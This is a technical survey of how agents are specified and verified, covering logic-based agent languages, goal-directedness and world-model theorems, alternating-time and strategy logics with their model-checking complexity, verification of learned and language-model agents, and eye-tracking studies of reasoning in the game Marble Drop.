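Other researchers looked for logical specifications that a computer could run directly. Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003), in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, compared six such languages by writing the same orange-selling agent in each. The agent accepts offers of €2 or more if it has enough stock, refuses offers of €1 or less, and answers any offer in between with the average of that offer and €2. One of the languages extends Golog, in which a programmer can write "do this or that" without choosing. The interpreter then searches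 for a sequence of actions that provably completes the program. According to Mascardi and colleagues, most executable languages of this kind were too slow and too hard to scale up for anything except simple prototypes, but useful for finding errors in a specification early.

Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues (2008) say in *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* that their original motivation was the gap between Rao and Georgeff's logics and working agents. Their agents can adopt unfinished plans. For example, an agent that has to buy a plane ticket from Madrid to Denver plans to buy it online, and adds steps to check that it has an internet connection and that the airline sells such tickets online. The logical description also includes the order in which the agent observes, plans and acts, so a designer can change that order.

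This narrows the gap, but partly by moving the specification down a level, since stating the order in which an agent observes and plans already describes part of its procedure.

### Telling an agent from a device

These methods all assume that the designer knows which system is the agent. With a trained network or an animal, we may first have to find that out. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's stances into a calculation. It describes a device directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by what it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. An object that always moves north is easy to describe as a device. If an object instead finds its way around different walls to the same square from any starting point, the agent description soon becomes more probable. The result depends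 on which devices and goals one considers, and on their prior probabilities.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) uses a causal test instead. Roughly, an agent is a system that would have behaved differently if its actions had affected the world differently. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. Whether a trained network counts as an agent can likewise depend on whether its training is included. With its weights fixed, it may fail to adapt, but it would have learned something else if its developers had trained it in the altered world.

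Other researchers measure how goal-directed a system is. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some degree of reliability, than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. If it always goes to the cheese, the assumption is worth one bit per choice, and if it ignores the cheese, nothing. If it finds the cheese 80% of the time, the value is

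$$0.8 \log_2 \frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits.}$$

A simple mechanism can still get a high score. If the cheese is always on the right, a toy that only turns right also scores one bit. Following Kenton's test, one could move the cheese to distinguish this toy from one that turns toward the cheese.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) separated models' willingness from their ability. They measured how well each model did on parts of a task, used this to work out how well it could do on the whole task, and compared that with how well it actually did. Most of the models did worse than they were able to, and prompts meant to motivate them had only a moderate effect.

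### What competence implies about the inside

None of these tests shows what an agent must contain. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to the world without an internal model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at enough different goals must have such a model.

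The phrase "world model" is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. For Richens and colleagues it means an estimate, for each state and each action, of the probability *q* that the action leads to a given next state. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
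- The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness.
- Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching a door and then being through it at the next step, or a choice between several sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the depth, *n*.
- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the best agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

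Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate $\hat{q}$ of each such probability, with an error no larger than this:

$$|\hat{q} - q| \le \sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes, and a researcher who doesn't know this asks the agent to push it ten times. The agent bets with its first move, going left for at most *r* openings or right for more than *r*. When *r* is 6, the probability of more than six openings is 65%, so an ideal agent goes right. When *r* is 7, the probability of at most seven openings is 62%, so it goes left. From this switch, the researcher can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole model.

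A goal of ten pushes has depth 21, and at that depth the error bound for an ideal agent is about 0.14. For an agent only a tenth as successful as the best possible one, the bound is the same at depth 201. An agent therefore needs an accurate model for long tasks even if it usually fails at them.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one. The agent has to identify the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need an estimate of that likelihood. Agents with limited depth or some failures can also lack information about very rare events.

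A more basic limit is that the proof shows that the agent's choices contain the information in the model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent that simulates the door before choosing and an agent with a huge stored table of correct choices could behave identically. The behavioural specification constrains what information the agent must hold somewhere, but it does little to constrain the algorithm. Offering the agent these bets is also close to asking it for the probability directly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that after the right first move an agent can meet these goals by acting at random, because the goals set no time limit.

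*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a common type of agent cannot meet the demand for competence at every goal unless it is perfect. Agents of this type act without randomness and ignore how they reached their present state. For any δ below 1, every imperfect agent of this type breaks the condition at some depth. The paper instead gives guarantees for one transition at a time. Their error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* rather than 1/√*n*, but the procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check whether an agent knows a particular fact but cannot discover the fact.

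The proof needs only a small set of goals, and good average performance may be enough in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, yet the average error of the recovered model fell roughly as 1/√*n*. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a version of the theorem for average performance that also covers agents that choose partly at random.

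Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that cannot see everything, but only if the goals refer to the true state of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result can fail, because an agent whose observations never change can achieve such goals perfectly while knowing nothing about its surroundings.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask what an agent must store when nobody tells it which environment it is in. Two buildings might have identical lobbies, with the exit on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that nearly always gets out of both must reach each lobby with something different in its memory. If the exit is on the left in both, the agent can do equally well without remembering which building it is in. Nayebi makes the same point more generally, that such theorems cannot show that an agent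 must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

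## What do logics of strategic ability specify, and what do they leave open?

When several agents act in the same world, what each achieves depends on what the others do. A designer might want two robots to be able to avoid a collision however a third one drives, or want no intruder to be able to log in, whatever he tries. Belief-desire-intention logics describe an agent's attitudes, while logics of strategic ability directly express requirements like these, about what an agent or group can achieve whatever the others do.

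### Games and abilities

The logics describe a concurrent game structure, a game that moves from state to state in rounds. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) defines it by a finite set of states, a set of players, a set of actions, a rule for which actions each player may take in each state, and a transition function that gives the next state for every combination of actions. All players choose at the same time, and the game never ends. Each state is labelled with the basic facts that hold there, such as "collision".

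Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, set out the standard language for such games, usually shortened to ATL. Its formulas have this form:

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi\lor\varphi \mid \langle\!\langle A\rangle\!\rangle \mathsf{X}\varphi \mid \langle\!\langle A\rangle\!\rangle \mathsf{G}\varphi \mid \langle\!\langle A\rangle\!\rangle(\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi)$$

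Here *p* is a label and *A* is a group of players. **X** means "in the next state", **G** means "from now on" and **U** means "until". **F**φ means "eventually φ" and is short for "true until φ". The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true in a state if the members of *A* have strategies that together guarantee φ in every play from that state, whatever allowed moves the other players make.

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and each picks the north or the south lane. They pass if they pick different lanes and collide otherwise. Then ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩**X** pass is true, but ⟨⟨1⟩⟩**X** pass is false, because robot 2 might pick the same lane as robot 1. Robot 2 can't ensure a collision either. So proving that one side cannot guarantee a result does not prove that the other side can prevent it. But in a finite game where two players take turns and see everything, and one of them must win, one side always has a winning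 strategy. This is Zermelo's theorem, and its proof uses backward induction.

In the corridor, two joint strategies work, north–south and south–north, and the formula also leaves open which one the robots use. If two companies each build a robot and both know that the formula is true, the robots may still collide.

ATL requires exactly one temporal operator after each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, a restriction that the larger language ATL\* drops. A customer with one coin can get tea and can get coffee, so ⟨⟨c⟩⟩**F** tea and ⟨⟨c⟩⟩**F** coffee are both true. Saying that a single strategy gets both requires the ATL\* formula ⟨⟨c⟩⟩(**F** tea ∧ **F** coffee), which is false.

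### Giving strategies names

ATL has no way to refer to a particular strategy. Strategy Logic does: its formulas name strategies, quantify over them and assign them to players. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning about Strategies*, give the example of two players, α and β, who have a common strategy for avoiding failure whatever a third player γ does. In slightly modernised notation:

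$$\exists x\,\forall y\;(\alpha,x)(\beta,x)(\gamma,y)\;\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{fail}$$

Here (α, *x*) means that α follows strategy *x*. Since β also follows *x*, the formula requires both players to use the same strategy, as two copies of one program would. ATL cannot express this requirement. In the corridor, if both robots see the same history and follow the same strategy, they always pick the same lane and collide.

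The order of the quantifiers also matters. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a ship that can reach port by two routes and a pirate who can lie in wait. In a slightly simplified version of the example, the pirate must guard one of the routes and cannot wait in the harbour. Let ψ mean that the ship reaches port without being caught.

$$\exists y\,\forall x\;(\text{ship},y)(\text{pirate},x)\,\psi \qquad\qquad \forall x\,\exists y\;(\text{ship},y)(\text{pirate},x)\,\psi$$

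The first formula is false, because whichever route the ship chooses, some pirate guards it. The second is true, because for every pirate there is a ship that takes the other route. But the second formula doesn't specify how the ship would find out where the pirate is. In full Strategy Logic, the right choice of *y* may depend on everything in *x*, including what the pirate would do in situations that never arise. Mogavero and colleagues also study a smaller language, one-goal Strategy Logic, in which choosing the answering strategy requires only the moves that the other strategies prescribe at the relevant histories.

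### What the existence of a strategy amounts to

In both logics a strategy is a function that maps either the whole history of the game (with perfect recall) or only the current state (without memory) to a move. An ATL formula is true when some such function guarantees φ. This puts the formula at the computational level, but it covers only half of what Marr wanted there, since it doesn't explain why anyone should want φ.

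In the board game Hex, we can prove that the first player has a winning strategy on an equal-sided board of any size without identifying any useful moves. Hex cannot end in a draw, so one of the two players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it were the second player. An extra stone never hurts a player in Hex, so the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if she were second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have the winning strategy.

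Van Benthem, in *Reasoning About Strategies*, treats "player *i* has a strategy" and "player *i* can win with the strategy σ" as descriptions of the same game at two levels of detail. The second can be trivial even though it names a strategy, because a player can always follow the strategy "be successful", which is to make any move that leaves one still able to win. In a finite game this works whenever any strategy does, but in an endless game it can fail, because a player might keep the ability to win for ever without using it. The strategy is uninformative because its test refers to the future. Van Benthem observes that most real strategies are informative because they test only the present or the past. He also points out that the first form is indispensable for saying that a player has no winning strategy at all, since no named strategy can express that. Most security requirements are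 of this kind.

Checking where the ATL formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩**F** *p* is true takes an algorithm, which starts with the set of states labelled *p*. It then adds every state in which the group has a joint action that leads into the set whatever the others do, and repeats this step until there is nothing to add. Recording the action that qualified each new state also produces a winning strategy. But a player can win without running anything like the checker's procedure. The distinction resembles the one between the algorithm that trains a network and the algorithm the network has learned.

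### The safe with a hidden code

A safe has a one-digit code, either 0 or 1. The game has a state for each code, and the agent can enter 0 or 1. The right digit opens the safe and the wrong one jams it for good. The checking procedure above quickly finds a winning strategy, which is to enter 0 if the code is 0 and 1 if the code is 1.

An agent that cannot see the code cannot follow this strategy, because it can follow only a uniform strategy, one that prescribes the same move in situations the agent cannot tell apart.

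| Uniform strategy | Code is 0 | Code is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enter 0 | opens | jams |
| Enter 1 | jams | opens |

In each state some move opens the safe, yet no uniform strategy opens it in both. Whether the agent has the ability to open it depends on which of logicians' two definitions of ability under imperfect information is used. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) requires a uniform strategy but considers only what it achieves from the actual state. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩**X** open is then true in both states, because "enter 0" opens the safe if the code is 0 and "enter 1" opens it if the code is 1. Vester requires one strategy that works from every state that some member of the group cannot distinguish from the actual one, so the formula is false in both states.

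The first definition requires only that the agent have a winning move, while the second requires it to know which move that is. The agent can work out that one of its two moves will open the safe, but it doesn't know which. As with the ship, the difference is in the order of the quantifiers. For every code there is a winning move, but no single move wins for every code.

Which definition to use depends on whose ability is at stake. The second is clearly the right one for the owner, who has to be able to get in. But it also counts the safe as secure against a burglar who has an even chance of guessing the code, because by that definition he is unable to open it. The first definition at least shows that he might succeed. Stating the risk itself requires a probabilistic version of ATL, which can express that a group has a strategy with at least a given chance of success.

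### Limits on memory, size and computing time

A uniform strategy can be any function of the information the agent actually has. For example, an agent that makes one of two observations in each round has 2,097,150 possible histories over the first 20 rounds, and a strategy with perfect recall can specify a move for each one independently.

Vester limits memory by representing a strategy with *k* memory states as a machine that reads an observation, updates its memory and outputs an action. Suppose that entering the wrong digit now does nothing, so the agent can try again. A memoryless agent sees the same closed safe every time, so it enters the same digit forever. With two memory states, the agent can remember its last try, so it enters 0, then 1, and opens the safe. A safe with a four-digit code needs 10,000 memory states, because the machine can output at most one new action per memory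 state while its observation stays the same.

Yet the rule for trying every four-digit code is very short: add one to the last number tried. Natural strategies limit the length of the description instead. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, describe them as ordered lists of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent uses the first rule whose condition holds. Their example of a voter has seven rules, of which these are the first two and the last:

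1. If you have a ballot and haven't scanned it, scan it.
2. If you have scanned it and haven't voted, enter your vote.
7. Otherwise, do nothing.

A strategy's size is the number of symbols in its conditions, which may also refer to the past. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩$^{\le k}$φ means that the group has a strategy of total size at most *k* that ensures φ. This bound constrains the algorithm, because it restricts how the agent represents its strategy. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues note that a finite machine can be exponentially larger than the list of rules it reproduces. A strategy that is simple in one notation may therefore be impractically large in another.

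Resource bounds mostly restrict the task rather than the agent's procedure. In resource-bounded versions of ATL, each action uses up a supply such as fuel or money, and a formula states that the group can succeed within a budget. A delivery robot that needs three trips at 4 units of charge each can do the job with a budget of 12 but not 10. Even an agent of unlimited intelligence would face this limit. A resource bound limits the agent's procedure only if the resource is computation. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) adds another quantitative requirement, on the average payoff over an endless play.

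Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, do limit computation. They think fixed limits on a strategy's size are arbitrary, because there is no good reason to accept a 10-symbol recipe for getting an espresso but reject an 11-symbol one as too complicated. Instead, they look at how a strategy's running time grows across a family of increasingly large games. They model a strategy as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads a description of the game and the history so far and outputs a move.

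One example is a coffee machine on which Alice and then Bob make a series of choices, each time requesting sugar or skipping. The machine counts the requests, *m*, and sweetens Bob's cup if the *m*th Fibonacci number is odd. (In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number is the sum of the two before it.) Bob can always get a sweet espresso by skipping until his last choice, then requesting sugar only if the current Fibonacci number is even. No two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers are both even, so the next one will be odd.

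This strategy is a single function, but Bob can compute it in several ways. The obvious recursive calculation of Fibonacci numbers takes exponential time, while storing the intermediate results makes it linear. He can also skip the calculation, because a Fibonacci number is even exactly when its position is a multiple of three. An ordinary ATL formula does not distinguish these three methods. Dima and Jamroga's version distinguishes an ability that requires exponential time from one that requires only polynomial time, though here Bob has both.

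Sometimes only the slower ability exists. In another game, a refuter secretly picks one clause of a logical formula, such as (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃). A verifier then goes through the variables in order, setting each to true or false, and wins if the chosen clause comes out true. The verifier sees only which variable is next, so its answers have to be the same for every clause. If it could see the clause, winning would be easy even for a contradictory formula. In the example, setting x₁ and x₃ to true wins against both clauses. A winning strategy is therefore an assignment of truth values that satisfies the whole formula, and finding one is NP-hard.

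Dima and Jamroga prove that no polynomial-time procedure wins all the winnable games of this kind, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (P = NP). But any single winnable game can be won by a very fast strategy that reads the answers from a short list. Whoever prepares the list does the hard computation, so an agent's speed during play is poor evidence of how hard its strategy was to find. The definition also doesn't require the agent to be able to verify that its strategy wins.

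### What it costs to check a formula

Model checking means deciding by computer whether a formula is true of a given game. For plain ATL with full information, the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the game and the length of the formula. It can still take a long time, because the number of joint states in a game grows exponentially with the number of components. For example, ten components with ten states each have ten billion joint states.

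The state-by-state method fails when information is hidden, because it would record "enter 0" for one code and "enter 1" for the other, even though the agent can't tell which code is set. The checker has to consider whole uniform strategies instead. Even when these use no memory, their number grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent can tell apart, just as the number of guest lists grew with the number of guests.

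With hidden information and perfect recall, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a group of players has a winning strategy. Dima and Ţiplea prove this by turning any Turing machine into a three-player game. Roughly, the third player secretly picks a square of the machine's tape, or a border between two squares, and the other two must simulate what happens there as the machine runs. Player 1 cannot tell a square from the border on one side of it, and player 2 cannot tell it from the border on the other side. Their actions on neighbouring squares therefore have to match throughout the tape, and only a faithful simulation of the machine avoids an error. If the machine halts, they have no correct move left. So the two players can avoid errors for ever exactly when the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide for all machines. Dima and Jamroga show that the winning strategy,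 when there is one, runs in polynomial time, even though no algorithm can always determine whether it exists.

The proof depends on two players who each see something that the other doesn't. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) show in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that checking is still possible in some restricted cases, such as hierarchical observation, where one can rank the players so that each sees at least as much as the next. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) list the known complexity results for natural strategies in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*. These results depend on whether the size limit is fixed in advance or given as part of the input.

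| Logic and permitted strategies | Cost in the worst case | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, full information | linear in the game and in the formula | Alur and colleagues |
| ATL\* or one-goal Strategy Logic, full information | 2EXPTIME-complete | Mogavero and colleagues |
| Full Strategy Logic, full information | decidable but non-elementary | Mogavero and colleagues |
| ATL, hidden information, no memory or bounded memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Vester |
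| ATL\*, hidden information, no memory or bounded memory | PSPACE-complete | Vester |
| ATL, hidden information, finite memory without a bound, three or more players | undecidable | Vester |
| ATL, hidden information, perfect recall | undecidable | Dima and Ţiplea |
| ATL\*, hierarchical observation, perfect recall | decidable | Berthon, Maubert and Murano |
| ATL, memoryless natural strategies, fixed size limit | polynomial | Aruta and colleagues |
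| ATL, memoryless natural strategies, variable size limit | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Aruta and colleagues |
| Probabilistic ATL, natural strategies without randomness | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Berthon, Katoen and colleagues |
| Probabilistic ATL, natural strategies with randomness | in EXPSPACE | Berthon, Katoen and colleagues |
| Computationally feasible strategies | undecidable, even for a single game | Dima and Jamroga |

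A Δ₂ᴾ problem could be solved in polynomial time if each answer to an NP problem took only one step, but all known methods for the hardest Δ₂ᴾ problems take exponential time. PSPACE allows a polynomial amount of memory and EXPSPACE an exponential amount. In 2EXPTIME, the number of steps can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For a non-elementary problem, no tower of such powers with a fixed height bounds the number of steps.

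Limiting an agent's memory makes an undecidable checking problem decidable, but limiting its computing time does not, so a more realistic description of the agent doesn't reliably make checking harder or easier.

### Learned agents and language models

A trained agent already has a strategy, so one can ask what it will do instead of what it could ensure. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) takes agents that learned to play by trial and error and fixes each one's choice in every state. This produces a Markov chain, a system that moves by chance alone, and a standard checker can compute the probability of any event in it. For three agents collecting coins on a small grid, the probability of a collision was 36%. In a simplified Pokémon battle near its end, one agent used its last healing item with probability 65%. That check covered 6,720 states and took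 almost seven minutes, but the check of a full-length battle had not finished after 24 hours. The method treats each network as a function to query, so its results are exact but don't explain how the network chooses. The results also don't concern strategic ability, because no agent in the model has a choice left.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues keep the choice and use Strategy Logic to train agents. Their software scores how well each play satisfies the temporal part of a formula, and the agent receives that score as its reward. For a formula of the form "for every opponent there is a response", the agent also learns to infer from its observations what kind of opponent it faces. In one football task, these responsive agents scored 47 goals in 100 attempts against familiar opponents and 37 against new ones. Agents trained to find one strategy for all opponents scored 12 against familiar opponents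 and 14 against new ones. The responsive agents had nearly twice as many parameters, which may account for part of the gap, and in a simple combat game both kinds of agent did almost equally well.

The training objective, however, is much weaker than "for every opponent". It is an average over a library of opponents that the researchers produced with standard learning algorithms, so an agent with a perfect score could still lose to an opponent outside the library. A filter also keeps experience with purely random opponents out of the training. The proofs connecting the reward to the original formula rely on assumptions, such as that the internal summary of the opponent's strategy loses no information.

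Aruta and colleagues get a firmer guarantee by separating the search for a strategy from the check. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads a description of a game and proposes a natural strategy, which a conventional model checker accepts or rejects. If the checker rejects it, the language model tries again using the checker's diagnosis. The outcome was correct on 92% of 1,411 test problems. The language model proposed a losing strategy in 41 cases and failed to produce one in 72 cases where plain ATL indicated that the group could win. Some of those 72 failures may have been correct, because a group that can win may have no winning strategy within the size limit. The approach handled games with 50 states and 11 cooperating agents in about 200 seconds, while an exhaustive tool ran out of time at 14 states. However, the approach can't show that no strategy exists, as exhaustive search can.

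Here the language model designs strategies rather than acting as a player. Work on verifying agents that are themselves built on language models is less advanced. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found two that verified systems of several agents, neither of which used ATL. They point out that such agents don't see one another's internal reasoning, so the realistic case involves hidden information, which makes the problem undecidable if the agents also have perfect recall. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so its memory is bounded and the problem is technically decidable. But this doesn't help in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens.

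For this reason, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) replaces full model checking with checks of individual messages against fixed rules while the agents negotiate. These checks are fast enough for a live system, but they cannot establish what a coalition of agents could bring about.

Every method that proves something also needs a game model, which someone has to supply. Gross's method needs the environment written in a model checker's language, with every state fully visible to the agents. For Aruta and colleagues, five experts built the original games by hand, and software then varied them. Rafieioskouei and colleagues use a simulator instead, but someone must still label its states with the facts that the formula mentions. When people estimate a game from data, its probabilities are uncertain, and *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends ATL checking to games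 whose transition probabilities are not fixed.

Missing actions are a worse problem in a model than inexact probabilities, and the damage depends on whose actions are missing. If ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true in a model that omits some of group *A*'s actions, it stays true when those actions are added, because the group can ignore them. But adding actions that belong to anyone else may make it false. For the security requirement that an intruder has no way in, the missing actions that matter are the intruder's, which are the hardest to list.

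One way around this is to treat the language model as one of the opponents, able to output anything its interface permits. A proof that the surrounding software can keep the system safe then holds no matter what algorithm the language model has learned, provided the software and the interface behave as specified in the game. However, many useful guarantees will be false in such a game because they depend on the language model performing its task.

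## Can a logical description of strategies predict how a player reasons?

An ATL formula can express that a player has a winning strategy, but two players can follow the same strategy and work out their moves differently. Logicians and psychologists, many of them at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, have tried to write logical descriptions that also cover how players work out their moves. They test these descriptions with a small computer game called Marble Drop, recording which moves people make, where they look and how long they take.

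### Two ways to reach the same move

In Marble Drop, a white marble rolls past a row of four bins. Player 1 can drop it into bin A, which ends the game, or let it roll on. Player 2 then has the same choice at bin B. If the marble gets past B, Player 1 chooses between C and D. Each bin contains a prize for each player, which the game shows as a marble in one of four shades, with darker shades worth more. With numbers in place of shades, one game looks like this:

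| Bin | Who can choose it | Player 1's prize | Player 2's prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Player 1, at the start | 2 | 1 |
| B | Player 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | Player 1, at the end | 3 | 2 |
| D | Player 1, at the end | 1 | 4 |

Each player wants the best possible prize for themselves, and both know this.

Backward induction starts from the last choice, where Player 1 would take C because 3 is better than 1. Player 2 would therefore get only 2 by letting the marble roll on, so she would stop it at B and take 3. At the first choice, Player 1 compares the 2 in A with the 4 in B, so he lets the marble roll.

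Forward reasoning with backtracking starts from the first choice. Player 1 notices that his best prize is in B and wonders whether Player 2 would stop there. Her best prize is in D, so she might prefer to let the marble roll on. But she can see that he would choose C at the end, which would leave her with 2. He goes back to her choice, concludes that she would stop at B and take 3, and lets the marble roll.

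Both procedures give the same move, and not only in this game. Szymanik, Meijering and Verbrugge (2013) point out in *Using intrinsic complexity of turn-taking games to predict participants' reaction times* that a player who keeps backtracking whenever the best prize is out of reach eventually reaches the same answer as backward induction. So even a complete record of a flawless player's moves would not show which procedure the player used.

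### Where players look

In *What Eye Movements Can Tell about Theory of Mind*, Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues (2012) tracked the eyes of 23 psychology students who played as Player 1 against a computer that they knew would aim for its own best prize. The students chose the right first move in around 90% of the games (94% by the group's later count). In earlier experiments that presented games with the same structure less intuitively, people were right only about 60–70% of the time. The new display, or the step-by-step training that came with it, made the problem easier without changing the game in any way that matters to game theory.

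For each procedure, the researchers wrote down the order in which a player should look at the prizes. A player using backward induction, for example, should look at Player 1's prizes in D and C, then Player 2's in C and B, then Player 1's in B and A. Each pair can be viewed in either order, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences. The researchers then counted how many glances they would have to add, delete or replace to turn the recorded sequence into the nearest predicted one, and divided by the length of the longer sequence. If a player followed the backward order but also glanced once at Player 2's prize in D, one of the seven glances would have to be deleted, giving a distance of 1/7, or about 0.14.

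The recorded sequences were closer to forward reasoning with backtracking. For about the first two seconds, the students mostly compared prizes from left to right. After that, they compared them in each direction about equally often.

One objection is that people may look over the bins from left to right before they start to reason. Meijering and colleagues reply that the students also kept looking at the trapdoors, which were the same in every game, so the only reason to look at them was to work out what a player would do there. The distance measure is a bigger worry, because the predictions for forward reasoning also include a backward part, which makes them longer, and a long recorded sequence will tend to be closer to a long prediction. The study is therefore better evidence against pure backward induction than for this particular alternative. Some early right-to-left comparisons also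 suggest that the students did reason backward in some of the games.

Other experiments have found similar gaps between moves and reasoning. According to the review *Eye Movements in Strategic Choice*, untrained players did not use backward induction in a three-round bargaining game. In another study it describes, the models that best fitted people's choices did not fit their eye movements, and vice versa.

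### Counting the steps

Why would anyone prefer forward reasoning, when it means keeping several possible outcomes in mind? Szymanik, Meijering and Verbrugge ran both procedures on every possible Marble Drop game with three choices. There are 24 ways to arrange four prizes for each player, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 games. Backward induction always took six steps. Forward reasoning with backtracking took anywhere from one to eight:

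| Steps needed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of games | 288 | 72 | 48 | 56 | 16 | 96 |

The average is just over three, so forward reasoning saves about half the work in a randomly chosen game. But the experimenters had selected games that required thinking about all three choices, and in this harder subset backward induction would have been more efficient on average. The students didn't know this and may have been using a habit that suits most games of this kind. The simulation can't confirm that explanation, because the researchers had derived their version of forward reasoning from the same students' eye movements.

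Szymanik and colleagues also tried to predict how long the students would take without listing any steps. They took the smallest part of the game tree that contains both the start and Player 1's best prize, and counted how often the turn changes hands within it. The turn never changes hands if the best prize is in A, changes once if it is in B, and changes twice if it is in C or D. They expected games with more changes to be harder, and therefore expected faster answers when Player 1 could get the best prize. The students were faster in those games, and among them took longer when forward reasoning needed more steps. In the games where the best prize was out of reach, the number of steps made no clear difference, but it only ranged from six to eight.

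According to their article, analyses like this lie between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. The number of turns is a property of the game, but it predicts which games will be harder, which simply stating the right move for each game does not. The analysis also includes a guess about the players' procedure. Someone using backward induction has to consider every choice wherever the best prize is, so the prize's position should make no difference. It matters only if players start by looking for their best prize.

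*Computational and algorithmic models of strategies in turn-based games* (Bergwerff, Meijering and colleagues, 2014) compared a model that predicted difficulty from the structure of each game with one that carried out forward reasoning with backtracking. The second model, which the paper placed at the algorithmic level, predicted reaction times better. The exact algorithm players use is less certain. *Using intrinsic complexity of turn-taking games to predict people's reasoning strategies* (Bergwerff, 2014), a bachelor's thesis, compared several procedures and found that a combination of forward reasoning and backward induction fitted the reaction times best.

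### Turning a formula into a prediction

To compare many such procedures, researchers need a systematic way to write them down. Ghosh and Verbrugge (2018), in *Studying strategies and types of players*, use a logical language for this that they had first developed with Meijering. Its basic formulas are rules that pair a condition with a move, much like the rules of a natural strategy. Here is one rule for Player 1 in Marble Drop, with the letters of the bins in place of the original symbols:

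$$\big[(\mathsf{root}\wedge\mathsf{turn}_1\wedge A\wedge\langle r\rangle\mathsf{turn}_2\wedge B\wedge(a_1<b_1)\wedge C\wedge\langle r\rangle\langle r\rangle\mathsf{turn}_1\wedge(b_2>c_2))\mapsto r\big]^1$$

The sign ∧ means "and", *r* is the move of letting the marble roll on, and *l* is the move of dropping it into the nearest bin. The parts of the formula mean the following:

- **root** and **turn**₁: the game is at its start, and it is Player 1's turn.
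- *A*: the move *l* leads to the prizes *a*₁ for Player 1 and *a*₂ for Player 2.
- ⟨*r*⟩**turn**₂: after one *r*, it is Player 2's turn.
- *B*: the moves *r* and *l* lead to the prizes *b*₁ and *b*₂.
- *a*₁ < *b*₁: Player 1 prefers B to A.
- *C*: the moves *r*, *r* and *l* lead to the prizes *c*₁ and *c*₂.
- ⟨*r*⟩⟨*r*⟩**turn**₁: after two *r* moves, it is Player 1's turn again.
- *b*₂ > *c*₂: Player 2 prefers B to C.
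- ↦ *r*: if all of this is true, play *r*. The 1 outside the bracket shows that the rule is for Player 1.

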